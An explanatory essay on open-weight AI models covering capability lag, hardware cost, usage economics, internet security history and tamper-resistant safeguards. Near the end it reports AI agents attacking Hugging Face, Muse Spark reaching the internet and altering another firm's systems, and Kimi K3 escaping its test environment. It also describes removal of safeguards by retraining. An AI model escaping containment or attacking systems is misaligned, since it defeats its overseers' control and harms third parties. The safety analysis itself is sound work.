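Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report estimated that open models are two to five months behind the frontier, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest. Hugging Face and Mozilla both want open models to do well, and their estimates are at the lower end. But no estimate is close to the several years that would make the first claim clearly false. Most of the disagreement is about whether open-weight models are a few months behind or more than half a year.

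For some purposes, how far open models lag behind closed ones matters less than whether they are good enough. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 per attack. Closed models were well ahead of GLM-5.3 by then, but an attacker didn't need a better model to do this.

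### From a file to a running model

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The size in gigabytes is easy to work out:

size = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion weights at 4 bits each takes 15 GB. The better consumer graphics cards have 24 GB or more of memory, so the model fits on one with room left for the text it is processing.

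Moonshot confirms that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and that it published them in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, the weights take up 1,400 GB. A common type of accelerator, a processor built for heavy computing such as AI, has 80 GB of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 of them to hold the weights alone.

The real files are somewhat bigger because the format stores a small scaling factor with each group of weights, and developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, downloaded K3 and measured 1,561 GB, or about 4.5 bits per weight. At that size, K3 would take 20 accelerators instead of 18. According to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and takes up 626 GB in the same format, which is also about 4.5 bits per weight. Adding an eighth to the result of the simple formula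 therefore gives a fair estimate.

| Model | Weights | Size by the formula, at 4 bits | What can hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 30 billion | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| Llama 2, largest version | 70 billion | 35 GB | Two consumer cards or one 80 GB accelerator |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | At least 7 accelerators of 80 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB (actual files 626 GB) | At least 8 |
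| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (actual files 1,561 GB) | At least 20 |

The French company Mistral released the weights of its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Running K3 takes more memory than its files occupy, because the system also needs working memory for each conversation. Hyperstack used 32 accelerators in four machines, which it priced at $64 an hour. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, K3 barely fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 accelerators. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Google Cloud spreads it over two or four machines. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving many customers, according to Northflank (2026), another hosting company.

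At $64 an hour, running K3 continuously costs about $46,000 a month. A large company, a university or a government can afford that, but few individuals can. Renting the same machines for four hours costs $256, so an individual who knows how to set them up could have a private copy of one of the strongest open models for an afternoon. The weights would still be on the machines of a cloud company, which would have a customer account and a payment record and so might be able to help stop misuse.

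K3 can run on much less hardware, but very slowly. It splits most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only 16 of 896 for each token (a word or piece of a word). About 104 billion weights are active at a time, which take up about 52 GB at 4 bits each. The next token may need different experts, so the rest must stay available, but they could be stored on an ordinary solid-state drive. If the drive reads 10 GB a second and the computer has to load all the active weights each time, every token takes about five seconds, and a 1,000-token answer takes almost an hour and a half. Keeping the most used weights in memory would help, but K3 always writes out its reasoning first, which can be much longer than the answer. A patient person might accept this for a single question, but it would be far too slow for long tasks such as the simulated cyberattack, which used up to 100 million tokens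 per run.

Small models therefore spread to people's own machines, which people can run without anyone else's involvement. The largest open models spread mostly to organisations that own or can rent a cluster of accelerators, and everyone else uses them through those organisations.

### When an ability reaches one graphics card

Most published estimates of the lag compare the best closed model with the best open one, which may need a cluster to run. The lag is longer for someone with one graphics card. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

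Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion weights, which take up about 20 GB at 4.5 bits each. Epoch's scores from 2026 place it at 144.9, between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). By this rough comparison, that level of capability took about ten to twelve months to reach a model that fits on a single graphics card. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also released in February 2026, scores almost 12 points higher than Qwen 3.5 Flash.

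This estimate is uncertain. The plausible range for the Qwen model's score is 141.0 to 151.4. At the top of that range, it would have matched GPT-5 from only six months earlier, and at the bottom it would be more than a year behind. Epoch also scored the version on Alibaba's servers. A 4-bit copy on a home computer would probably do slightly worse, and it would have less room for long documents or long tasks. A small model may also store fewer facts than a large one with the same score, because it has fewer weights.

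If the pattern holds, an ability that reaches the best open models after four to six months takes roughly another half a year to reach models that run on a single graphics card. The full wait is often the relevant one for misuse by amateurs, at least when the misuse needs a private copy of the model. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for specialised skills such as finding software flaws, where small models could take longer to catch up.

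### Why downloads do not count users

Many people judge how far open models have spread by their downloads. Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI, compared with about two million in 2025. Small models are popular there. Qwen3.8-27B, whose 27 billion weights would take up about 15 GB at 4.5 bits each, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month.

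Neither likes nor downloads measure how many people use a model. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Another company's testing system may download the same model every time it runs, hundreds of times a week, without anyone reading the output. People also get copies from other sites or pass files around inside an organisation. Instead of the original, many home users download a compressed copy that a volunteer has uploaded under a different name.

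Comparing countries by downloads is even harder. Download counts by country of origin show where a model's developer is based, not where its users are. If an American startup fine-tunes a Chinese model and publishes the result, its downloads could count for either country, depending on who is counting. A popular family of small models can also get far more downloads than a large model that is used for more work.

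The strongest open models in Epoch's data to May 2026 were Chinese. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, its predecessor K2.5 scored 148.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8. American and European developers have released larger models since then, including Ergo and Mistral Large 4. These scores indicate whose models someone would probably choose if they wanted the strongest one they could download, but they don't measure how many people depend on a model.

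### The internet's edge was a cheaper computer

In the 1990s, a home computer with a modem ran the same basic protocols as a large company's machines. It was slower, but its owner could use the same Web and publish a page that anyone online could read. With open models, the owner of a cheap computer gets a weaker model than the one a company runs on a cluster.

The internet's first users mostly shared expensive computers at universities, companies and government laboratories, and the public joined in large numbers only after personal computers became affordable. Organisations that run Kimi K3 today are in a similar position to those early sites. If hardware keeps getting cheaper, individuals may eventually run a model as good as K3 at home. Judging by how the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 has fallen, this could happen quite quickly.

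But developers also use cheaper computing to build bigger models. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the largest version of Llama 2 had three years earlier, while the memory on consumer graphics cards has grown far more slowly. Someone with a good home computer can probably run a model about as capable as the best one from a year ago, but the best models have improved since then. On the early Web, people with cheap computers could use the current protocols.

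## Whether open models bring the internet's kind of innovation

In *Internet Architecture and Innovation*, Barbara van Schewick, a professor of law and electrical engineering, tried to explain why the internet produced so many new applications. A review from Stanford Law School, where she teaches, lists four conditions that she thinks made this possible. Developers could choose what to build, users could choose what to use, network operators could not interfere with either choice, and trying an idea cost so little that a large and varied group of people could afford to do it.

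Variety matters because experts often misjudge new ideas. Two Stanford students with a better way of ranking search results could not find a buyer for it or a venture capitalist to fund them, so they built Google on very little money. Outsiders, rather than newspapers and record companies, also reinvented classified advertising (Craigslist and eBay) and music distribution (Napster). Van Schewick thinks large companies have different costs and motives, so they pass over ideas that someone with less to lose would try.

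A gatekeeper can discourage this kind of innovation without banning anything. Van Schewick worried mainly about access charges, which internet providers might demand from an application's owner for the right to reach the providers' customers. Students without funding could not have paid them. A provider that can raise the charge once an application succeeds can also take much of the reward, which makes developing one less attractive.

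Yoo (2016) argued that making a network general-purpose raises its cost and can obstruct some kinds of innovation. Many people experimenting separately may find new ideas faster, but some improvements need coordination.

### What paid access to a closed model already provides

Closed models can also make experiments cheap. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). At those prices, a thousand tests with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would have cost $7.50. Renting enough machines for a private copy of Kimi K3 costs about $64 an hour, so a student with an idea might well start with the closed model.

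Closed models do worse on interference. For example, Anthropic only partly reversed its policy on people training rival models. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, the company promised to tell users when it weakened Fable 5's answers but kept the restriction.

A company that hosts an open model can also refuse a customer, but the customer can usually take the same model elsewhere. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models by passing each request to a company that runs the chosen one. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five outlets, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

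| Van Schewick's condition | Paid access to a closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose what to build | Within the provider's terms | Yes, within the licence |
| Users choose what to use | Only while the provider offers it | Yes |
| Nobody in the middle can interfere | No | Yes for a private copy, and a hosted customer can switch |
| Trying an idea is cheap | Yes | Yes for small or hosted models, but not for a private copy of the largest |

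The price of a closed model is a little like an access charge, since the developer can add whatever margin customers will accept. But that margin also helps pay for the next model, whereas an internet provider charging Google would have been charging for connections its own customers had already paid for.

### The cheaper models that most customers passed over

Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. Their study is the source of Wheeler's figure that closed models account for about 80% of use. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, against $1.86 for closed models, and scored about 90% as high on graduate-level science questions.

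Some closed models were worse and more expensive than open ones. A Qwen model with 235 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and programming problems (52% to 46%) at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. After allowing for price and benchmark scores, the two economists estimated that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones, although some versions of this estimate were not statistically significant.

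They then estimated what customers could have saved. For each week, they looked for an open model that cost less than a given closed model and scored higher on a benchmark. If they found one, they assumed that all of the closed model's use moved to it. This would have cut OpenRouter customers' spending by about 70%. Applying the same percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market for all of 2025 gives savings of $24.8 billion, and other assumptions give between $20 billion and $48 billion.

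This estimate is rough and probably generous. OpenRouter carried only about 1% of the market or less. The calculation assumes that the new model would need the same number of tokens for each task, and it ignores the cost of switching, which Nagle accepts can be large. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* quotes him as saying that moving to an open model may be cheaper in the long run but will be costly in the short run. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter.

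Public benchmarks may also miss what customers are paying for. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that these benchmarks don't measure many of the most impressive improvements in closed models, particularly now that the models work as coding agents. This fits Yoo's point about coordination, since a company that trains a model and builds the software around it can adjust each to suit the other.

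Nagle and Yue treat the missing savings as a measure of how much customers value things other than price and benchmark scores. Some of these may be real advantages, such as reliability, and others may be mistaken beliefs. For example, some organisations they heard from wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors.

Their estimate of the savings open models already provided is much smaller. If open models had disappeared, their users would have had to pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for closed models at least as good. The gap exists partly because many customers could also have switched to cheap closed models. Neither estimate includes the gains that the internet's history would lead people to expect: new products, models people have adapted for themselves and knowledge that spreads to other developers.

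### What changed in 2026

Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed below 30% in 2025, peaking in August and then falling, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026, Chinese models, most of them open, overtook American ones in weekly use for the first time, according to *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026). By July they had more than four times the volume of American models. The five most used models that month were all Chinese and open-weight, according to *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026).

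CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese developers' share of tokens among the nine largest vendors rose from 15% to 52% in the year to April, while total volume grew 11-fold. The other vendors' volume therefore grew about sixfold, even though their share fell.

Token counts also give a lot of weight to cheap work. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026), so its average token cost about seven times as much as everyone else's. Some open models are free up to a limit, which further inflates their token counts relative to what people will pay.

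OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. Demirer and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young, startup-oriented app developers, and nearly half of the tokens they used recently went to programming. They have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. Many large companies buy directly from a developer or a cloud company and don't appear in the data. Cheng reports that Airbnb, which reporters had listed among the companies adopting Chinese models, told CNBC that it mainly uses American models and makes limited use of Chinese ones. Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work is probably closer to the overall figure than their share on OpenRouter.

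A more basic limit is that OpenRouter's figures cover only hosted models and leave out private copies. A developer who uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter sends a request and pays for the answer, as with a closed model. The figures are good evidence that open weights create price competition, but they don't show whether anyone built something that a closed provider would have prevented.

### Three weeks without Fable 5

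On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone after a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Some people took this as a reason to prefer open models. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music startup, told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that it was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, said that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable. Dawn doesn't report that either man moved his product to an open model.

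The newspaper also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of that shift can't have been a reaction to the directive, because Chinese developers already had more than half of the largest vendors' tokens in April. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 around the time of the withdrawal, and some developers would have tried it anyway. Comparing what Fable's own customers used before and after 12 June would be more informative, but that can't be done with OpenRouter's market shares.

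The withdrawal was also a mild test. Anthropic had released Fable only three days earlier, so few people could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and error messages directed Fable's users to the older Opus 4.8. Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that access returned on 1 July. Even then, many customers may not have thought Fable was worth its price. Willison concluded this from July billing data compiled by Ramp, which issues credit cards to businesses. Opus 4.8 alone took 28% of the spending on Anthropic's models in that data.

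Open models may still be valuable as insurance. Krikorian advises developers to keep an open model ready for use even if they mainly rely on a closed one. Demirer and colleagues report that more than half of firms use a single model in any given month, and that most of the others send over 90% of their work to one. A spare model produces few tokens until the main one fails, so usage figures will understate its value. A second closed model protects against one company's decision, but less well against a government's. Soon after the withdrawal, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6.

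### Work that needs the weights

Many people adapt open models, but there are few good measures of how useful the results are. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* gives a second-hand figure that 63% of new fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. This is some evidence of which models people like to adapt, but not of whether the adapted versions do anything new. Hugging Face's count of more than three million public models doesn't show that either, since it includes compressed copies, abandoned experiments and near-duplicates.

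By December 2025, Demirer and colleagues had counted only 434 open models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter, so very few of the models on Hugging Face become services that strangers pay for. But a hospital that adapts a model to its own records has no reason to sell the result, and a company may run its best version privately. The number of useful adaptations is therefore between hundreds and millions, a range too wide to be very helpful.

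The evidence is better for scientific research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which conclusions researchers can safely draw from each kind of model. A closed model is good enough for showing that something is possible, or for suggesting solutions that people can check. It is much less suitable for measuring how a model behaves, because the company can change the model without saying so. Between March and June 2023, for example, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

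A closed service also mixes the model with hidden instructions, filters and sometimes other tools, so a researcher can't tell which part produced an answer. Closed services often don't reveal the probability the model gave each answer, which matters if a doctor needs to know how confident it is in a diagnosis. Someone with the weights can keep using the same version, run it without the other parts and see the probabilities. They can also study the model's inner workings, which Michaelov and colleagues consider impossible with a closed model. Some questions would also require the training data or code.

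This is the clearest case of people doing something with open weights that they could not do by paying for access. The case is quite narrow, because it concerns research about models themselves. A biologist who uses a model to suggest a protein and then tests it in a laboratory can often use a closed model.

### Who keeps the gains

So far, token buyers seem to get most of the direct gains. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most of the newcomers served open models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured ability, according to Demirer and colleagues. OpenRouter charges a flat fee of about 5%, so its income per token fell by about 60% as customers chose cheaper models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026).

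Cloud companies and chip makers would gain if lower prices led people to use much more AI. Demirer and colleagues found that a 1% price cut increases use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If the figure were 1.1%, a 10% cut would increase use by about 12% but total spending by only about 1%. The estimate comes from daily price differences between companies hosting the same model, so it is weak evidence about the products that cheap models may make possible over several years.

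In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) expects value to move to data, distribution and applications, as it did when companies built Android and cloud businesses on Linux. If so, both startups and large companies with existing customers can profit from open models that other developers give away. Van Schewick's theory favours startups, but cheap models do not guarantee that startups will win.

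The developer of an open model has the least obvious reward. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used an economic model and data from Hugging Face to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the developer, so companies must be publishing for longer-term reasons. Those reasons may be good, but they can change, as Meta's did.

The internet began as a research network run by public bodies and later became a commercial one whose operators needed to make a profit, as van Schewick describes in an op-ed hosted by Stanford Law School. Its open protocols already existed by then, and nobody had to make money from publishing new ones. By contrast, all the heavily used models in Nagle and Yue's data came from companies.

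Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures work, worries that open weights discourage companies from investing in frontier models. Stout replies that customers will go on paying for closed models if they remain better, and that if customers leave, the closed models' extra ability wasn't worth the price. This is persuasive when open developers do their own research, but less so if they can cheaply copy each advance, because the company that paid for it might not recover its costs even if customers valued it highly. The White House has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. Stout treats the alleged copying as a failure to guard the paid service, but better guards would also make it harder for open models to keep up.

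### The missing comparison

No study has yet compared otherwise similar fields with and without open models. The nearest evidence is *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), which found that financial markets moved differently after open and closed releases. This suggests that investors may expect openness to matter for the economy, but it doesn't show whether open models lead to more innovation.

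Some hospitals have rules against sending patient records to an outside company, so they can use a capable model only if they run it themselves. Researchers could count the new tools these hospitals adopted before and after a good open model became available, and compare them with hospitals that were free to use closed models all along. Without that comparison, it would be hard to tell whether open weights made the difference, because closed models were improving over the same months.

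## Whether protection can be added after release

Even if open weights lead to products that closed models would not have, people still have to deal with misuse. Internet users faced the same problem, and engineers had to add protection while the network was running.

Some of the internet's designers saw early that adding security later would be difficult. In RFC 1287, a memo on two planning meetings, Clark, Chapin, Cerf and colleagues (1991) wrote that experience had shown how hard it was to add security to a set of protocols unless designers had built it in from the beginning. While discussing the internet's shortage of addresses, they also warned that "even small changes take a long time to deploy". The Web had then been public for only four months. Five years later, the first published specification of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, still had no encryption.

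### Why HTTPS spread and DNSSEC stalled

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) examines why secure versions of internet protocols spread so slowly, and distinguishes practical obstacles from economic ones. Practical obstacles are material difficulties, such as extra computing, interrupted service or old machines that cannot handle the new version. Economic obstacles arise when people could use the secure version but have too little reason to, often because it does them little good until others use it too. People may also refuse to pay for security because they are used to the price of the version without it.

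HTTPS, which encrypts traffic to websites, had to overcome both kinds. Netscape developed the encryption in the 1990s and HTTPS became a standard in 2000, but for years it was mostly used for payments, where the card industry required it. Website owners had to buy a certificate, which a browser uses to check that it has reached the right site, and even experts found it hard to install. Owners also lost little by not using HTTPS, since visitors bore most of the risk. In 2017, half of the most popular websites used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS.

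Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. The organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates free and automatically, which removed much of the practical difficulty. Browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites, so an owner who did nothing risked losing visitors. The US government also required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Each site that adopted HTTPS protected its own visitors immediately, whatever other sites did.

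DNSSEC has no such advantage. It protects the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a website's name into the numerical address of a machine. An attacker who forges an entry can send visitors to a fake site. With DNSSEC, which dates from 2005, the owner of a name can sign its entries so that other computers can detect a forgery. But a signature is useless unless those computers check it, and checking is useless for names that nobody has signed. Suppose that a share a of lookups are for signed names, and that computers check signatures on a share c of all lookups. If the two are unrelated, then

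protected share = a × c

If 10% of names are signed and 10% of lookups check signatures, only 1% of lookups are safe from forgery. An owner who signs a name while few computers check signatures gets almost no protection. This is partly why DNSSEC adoption is still below 10% more than twenty years after its introduction.

Two other upgrades are about half adopted. IPv6, which provides many more addresses, became a standard in 1998 and now serves around half of internet users. RPKI, which helps networks detect false claims about where to send traffic, reached 50% coverage only recently. In both cases, as with HTTPS and DNSSEC, the technology worked long before it came into wide use.

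On 1 January 1983 the operators of ARPANET, the military research network from which the internet grew, forced an upgrade by permanently disabling its old protocol, so everyone still using it had to move to TCP/IP. This worked on a small network with one authority in charge.

Bucknall and colleagues wrote this history as a warning about the protocols that connect AI agents to tools, particularly the Model Context Protocol (MCP). About 15 months after MCP's launch, a researcher had identified more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of machines. One early way of registering with a server was so hard to implement that a study found flaws in 96.6% of the servers it tested. MCP's maintainers replaced this method in November 2025 but kept it as a fallback so that existing software would keep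 working. So old weaknesses are already accumulating in the software around models, much as they did on the internet. Improving that software, at least, is the same sort of task as spreading HTTPS.

### What is different about published weights

Developers can release a safer model without the coordination that a protocol upgrade needs. But the new model is a separate file, so it leaves every old copy unchanged, whereas a protocol upgrade changes the machines people already use.

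*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company restored the previous version, which solved the problem for everyone. It could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

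Replacing a model can partly serve the purpose of upgrading it. Most people want a more capable model, so they will switch to a newer one without much persuasion and get whatever safeguards it has. Ordinary AI users could therefore become safer much faster than website visitors did.

The people who don't switch are a bigger problem, though. Website owners without HTTPS in 2017 probably lacked time, money or interest, and few can have wanted anyone to spy on their visitors. But criminals have a reason to keep the unprotected version of a model. If 99% of users moved to a safer model, the other 1% could still include nearly everyone who intended harm.

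How much this matters depends on how quickly an old model loses its value to criminals. Software companies fix the flaws that current models find, so an old model should gradually become less useful for breaking into up-to-date computers. But a model that can make a convincing fake photograph today will still be able to make one in ten years, and knowledge about dangerous viruses also ages slowly.

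The newer model may not stay safe either. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards that developers train into today's models, usually at little cost. Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with the safeguards removed, according to Özcan and colleagues, and hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because everyone else can download the result.

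Imperfect safeguards on open models are worth having, since many people will never look for an altered version. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the former Visa executive Mark MacCarthy disagrees with people who see no point in requiring them. He points out that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, and nobody treats that as a reason to leave them out. But the developer of a closed model can change it after a successful attack, while the developer of an open model has to anticipate the attack.

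### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have therefore tried to build hard-to-remove protection into the weights. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in managing the risks of open models, covering training data, training methods, testing, gradual release and tracing models after release. They accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing one too much work for most people.

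The most promising method so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on all the text. For the others, they first searched the text for terms associated with biological threats. About 8% of the documents in the main training set contained at least two of these terms. The strictest filter removed all such documents. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

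The team then tested the models on biology questions that are harmless themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. Each question in the original test had four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but still did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

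Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within several hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an older method that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful subjects. This matters because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it.

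A filtered model could still use dangerous information from a document someone gave it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who has found the document could simply read it, although a model might still help a beginner understand it. Circuit breaking reduced models' ability to use such documents, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. The researchers also trained models on false biology written by another model, hoping to make the missing facts harder to learn. They found no convincing benefit, and the false text often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

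Filtering also seems to work best against harms that depend on specialised knowledge found in a small share of documents. Other teams that filtered out toxic text got weaker results, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model can be abusive without precise facts. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. They also doubt that filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, where both depend on much the same knowledge.

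O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one retraining run took nearly 10 hours on a powerful accelerator, or about $50 at $5 an hour. The data may be a bigger obstacle. Another team had spent more than $200,000 creating the documents and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, and those were only a harmless substitute for dangerous material, which should be harder to collect.

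Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied filtering in a case where the removed data is easy to get. They trained protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and help biologists predict what a mutation will do. They trained models of several sizes, some on all the data and some without proteins from viruses. Increasing the size from 8 million to 3 billion weights improved the unfiltered model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but improved the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23, so the filter had removed much of the ability the developers wanted to remove and little else.

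But retraining on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the loss from filtering was in predictions for one family, the retroviruses, and predictions for some other families barely changed. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. They add that their tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

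Developers can filter a subject out of the training text, and they can also train a model against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text it took to retrain each model to the level of one trained on all the text.

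| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

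In the largest model, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the strongest open models are more than a thousand times larger. But the model also lost some knowledge of biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. Restoring the suppressed knowledge still took only 2 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text that the model had trained on. These figures are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different subjects, models and definitions of success.

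It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from filtering. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models may have little to do with the missing information, though their test of those models was small and short.

A developer can also train a model so that its dangerous knowledge ends up in a small, separate group of weights, then publish the model without that group and keep the complete version for vetted users. Maiwald and colleagues mention having both versions as an advantage over filtering, which produces only the weaker one. Someone could still retrain the published version, but fewer legitimate researchers would have a reason to, because they could ask for access to the complete one.

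The best current safeguards require an attacker to spend tens of dollars more on computing, have some skill and, for certain subjects, find scarce data. That may well stop a lone amateur, but only until somebody with more skill publishes an altered copy. Nobody knows how well these methods work outside the laboratory, a key gap in the evidence according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

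### How much harm open models add

Weak safeguards matter only if people use open models to do damage that they could not have done otherwise. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework in 2024 for estimating this marginal risk. It has six steps:

1. Say who might use an open model to do what harm.
2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
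4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines.
5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

For example, proving that an open model can write a phishing email only covers the first step. Criminals already send such emails, filters already catch many of them, and closed models can write them too. The framework is useful mainly because it makes people look for the missing evidence. Its weakness, which Özcan and colleagues described, is that the comparison changes with every release.

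Among the most discussed harms of open models, abusive imagery has the best evidence. Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children, according to Casper and colleagues. Evidence of what offenders use is more convincing than a test of what a model could do. The comparison with closed models is also fairly clear, because a company that runs an image generator can refuse the request, close the account and report the user. Casper and colleagues do not estimate how many of these images would exist without open models, but offenders' preference for open models suggests that the difference is large.

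There is more evidence that open models can be used for cybercrime than that they have caused damage. Researchers have found open models retrained specifically for malicious tasks, and GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. But the most serious incidents of 2026 involved closed models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and MacCarthy describes another incident in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. The open model Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment but did not break into anybody else's systems.

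These failures happened in testing, so they are weak evidence of what criminals do. But they show that closed models can cause the same kind of harm, and the best closed models are more capable than open ones, so a criminal who can get harmful help from a closed model may gain little from an open one. The open model's advantage to the criminal is that no provider can notice the pattern of requests or cut off access. Nobody has measured how much extra crime this makes possible.

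Almost all the evidence on biology is about the information models contain. MacCarthy recounts a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test shows that the model no longer refused, but not that its answer would have worked or went beyond what is available in a library.

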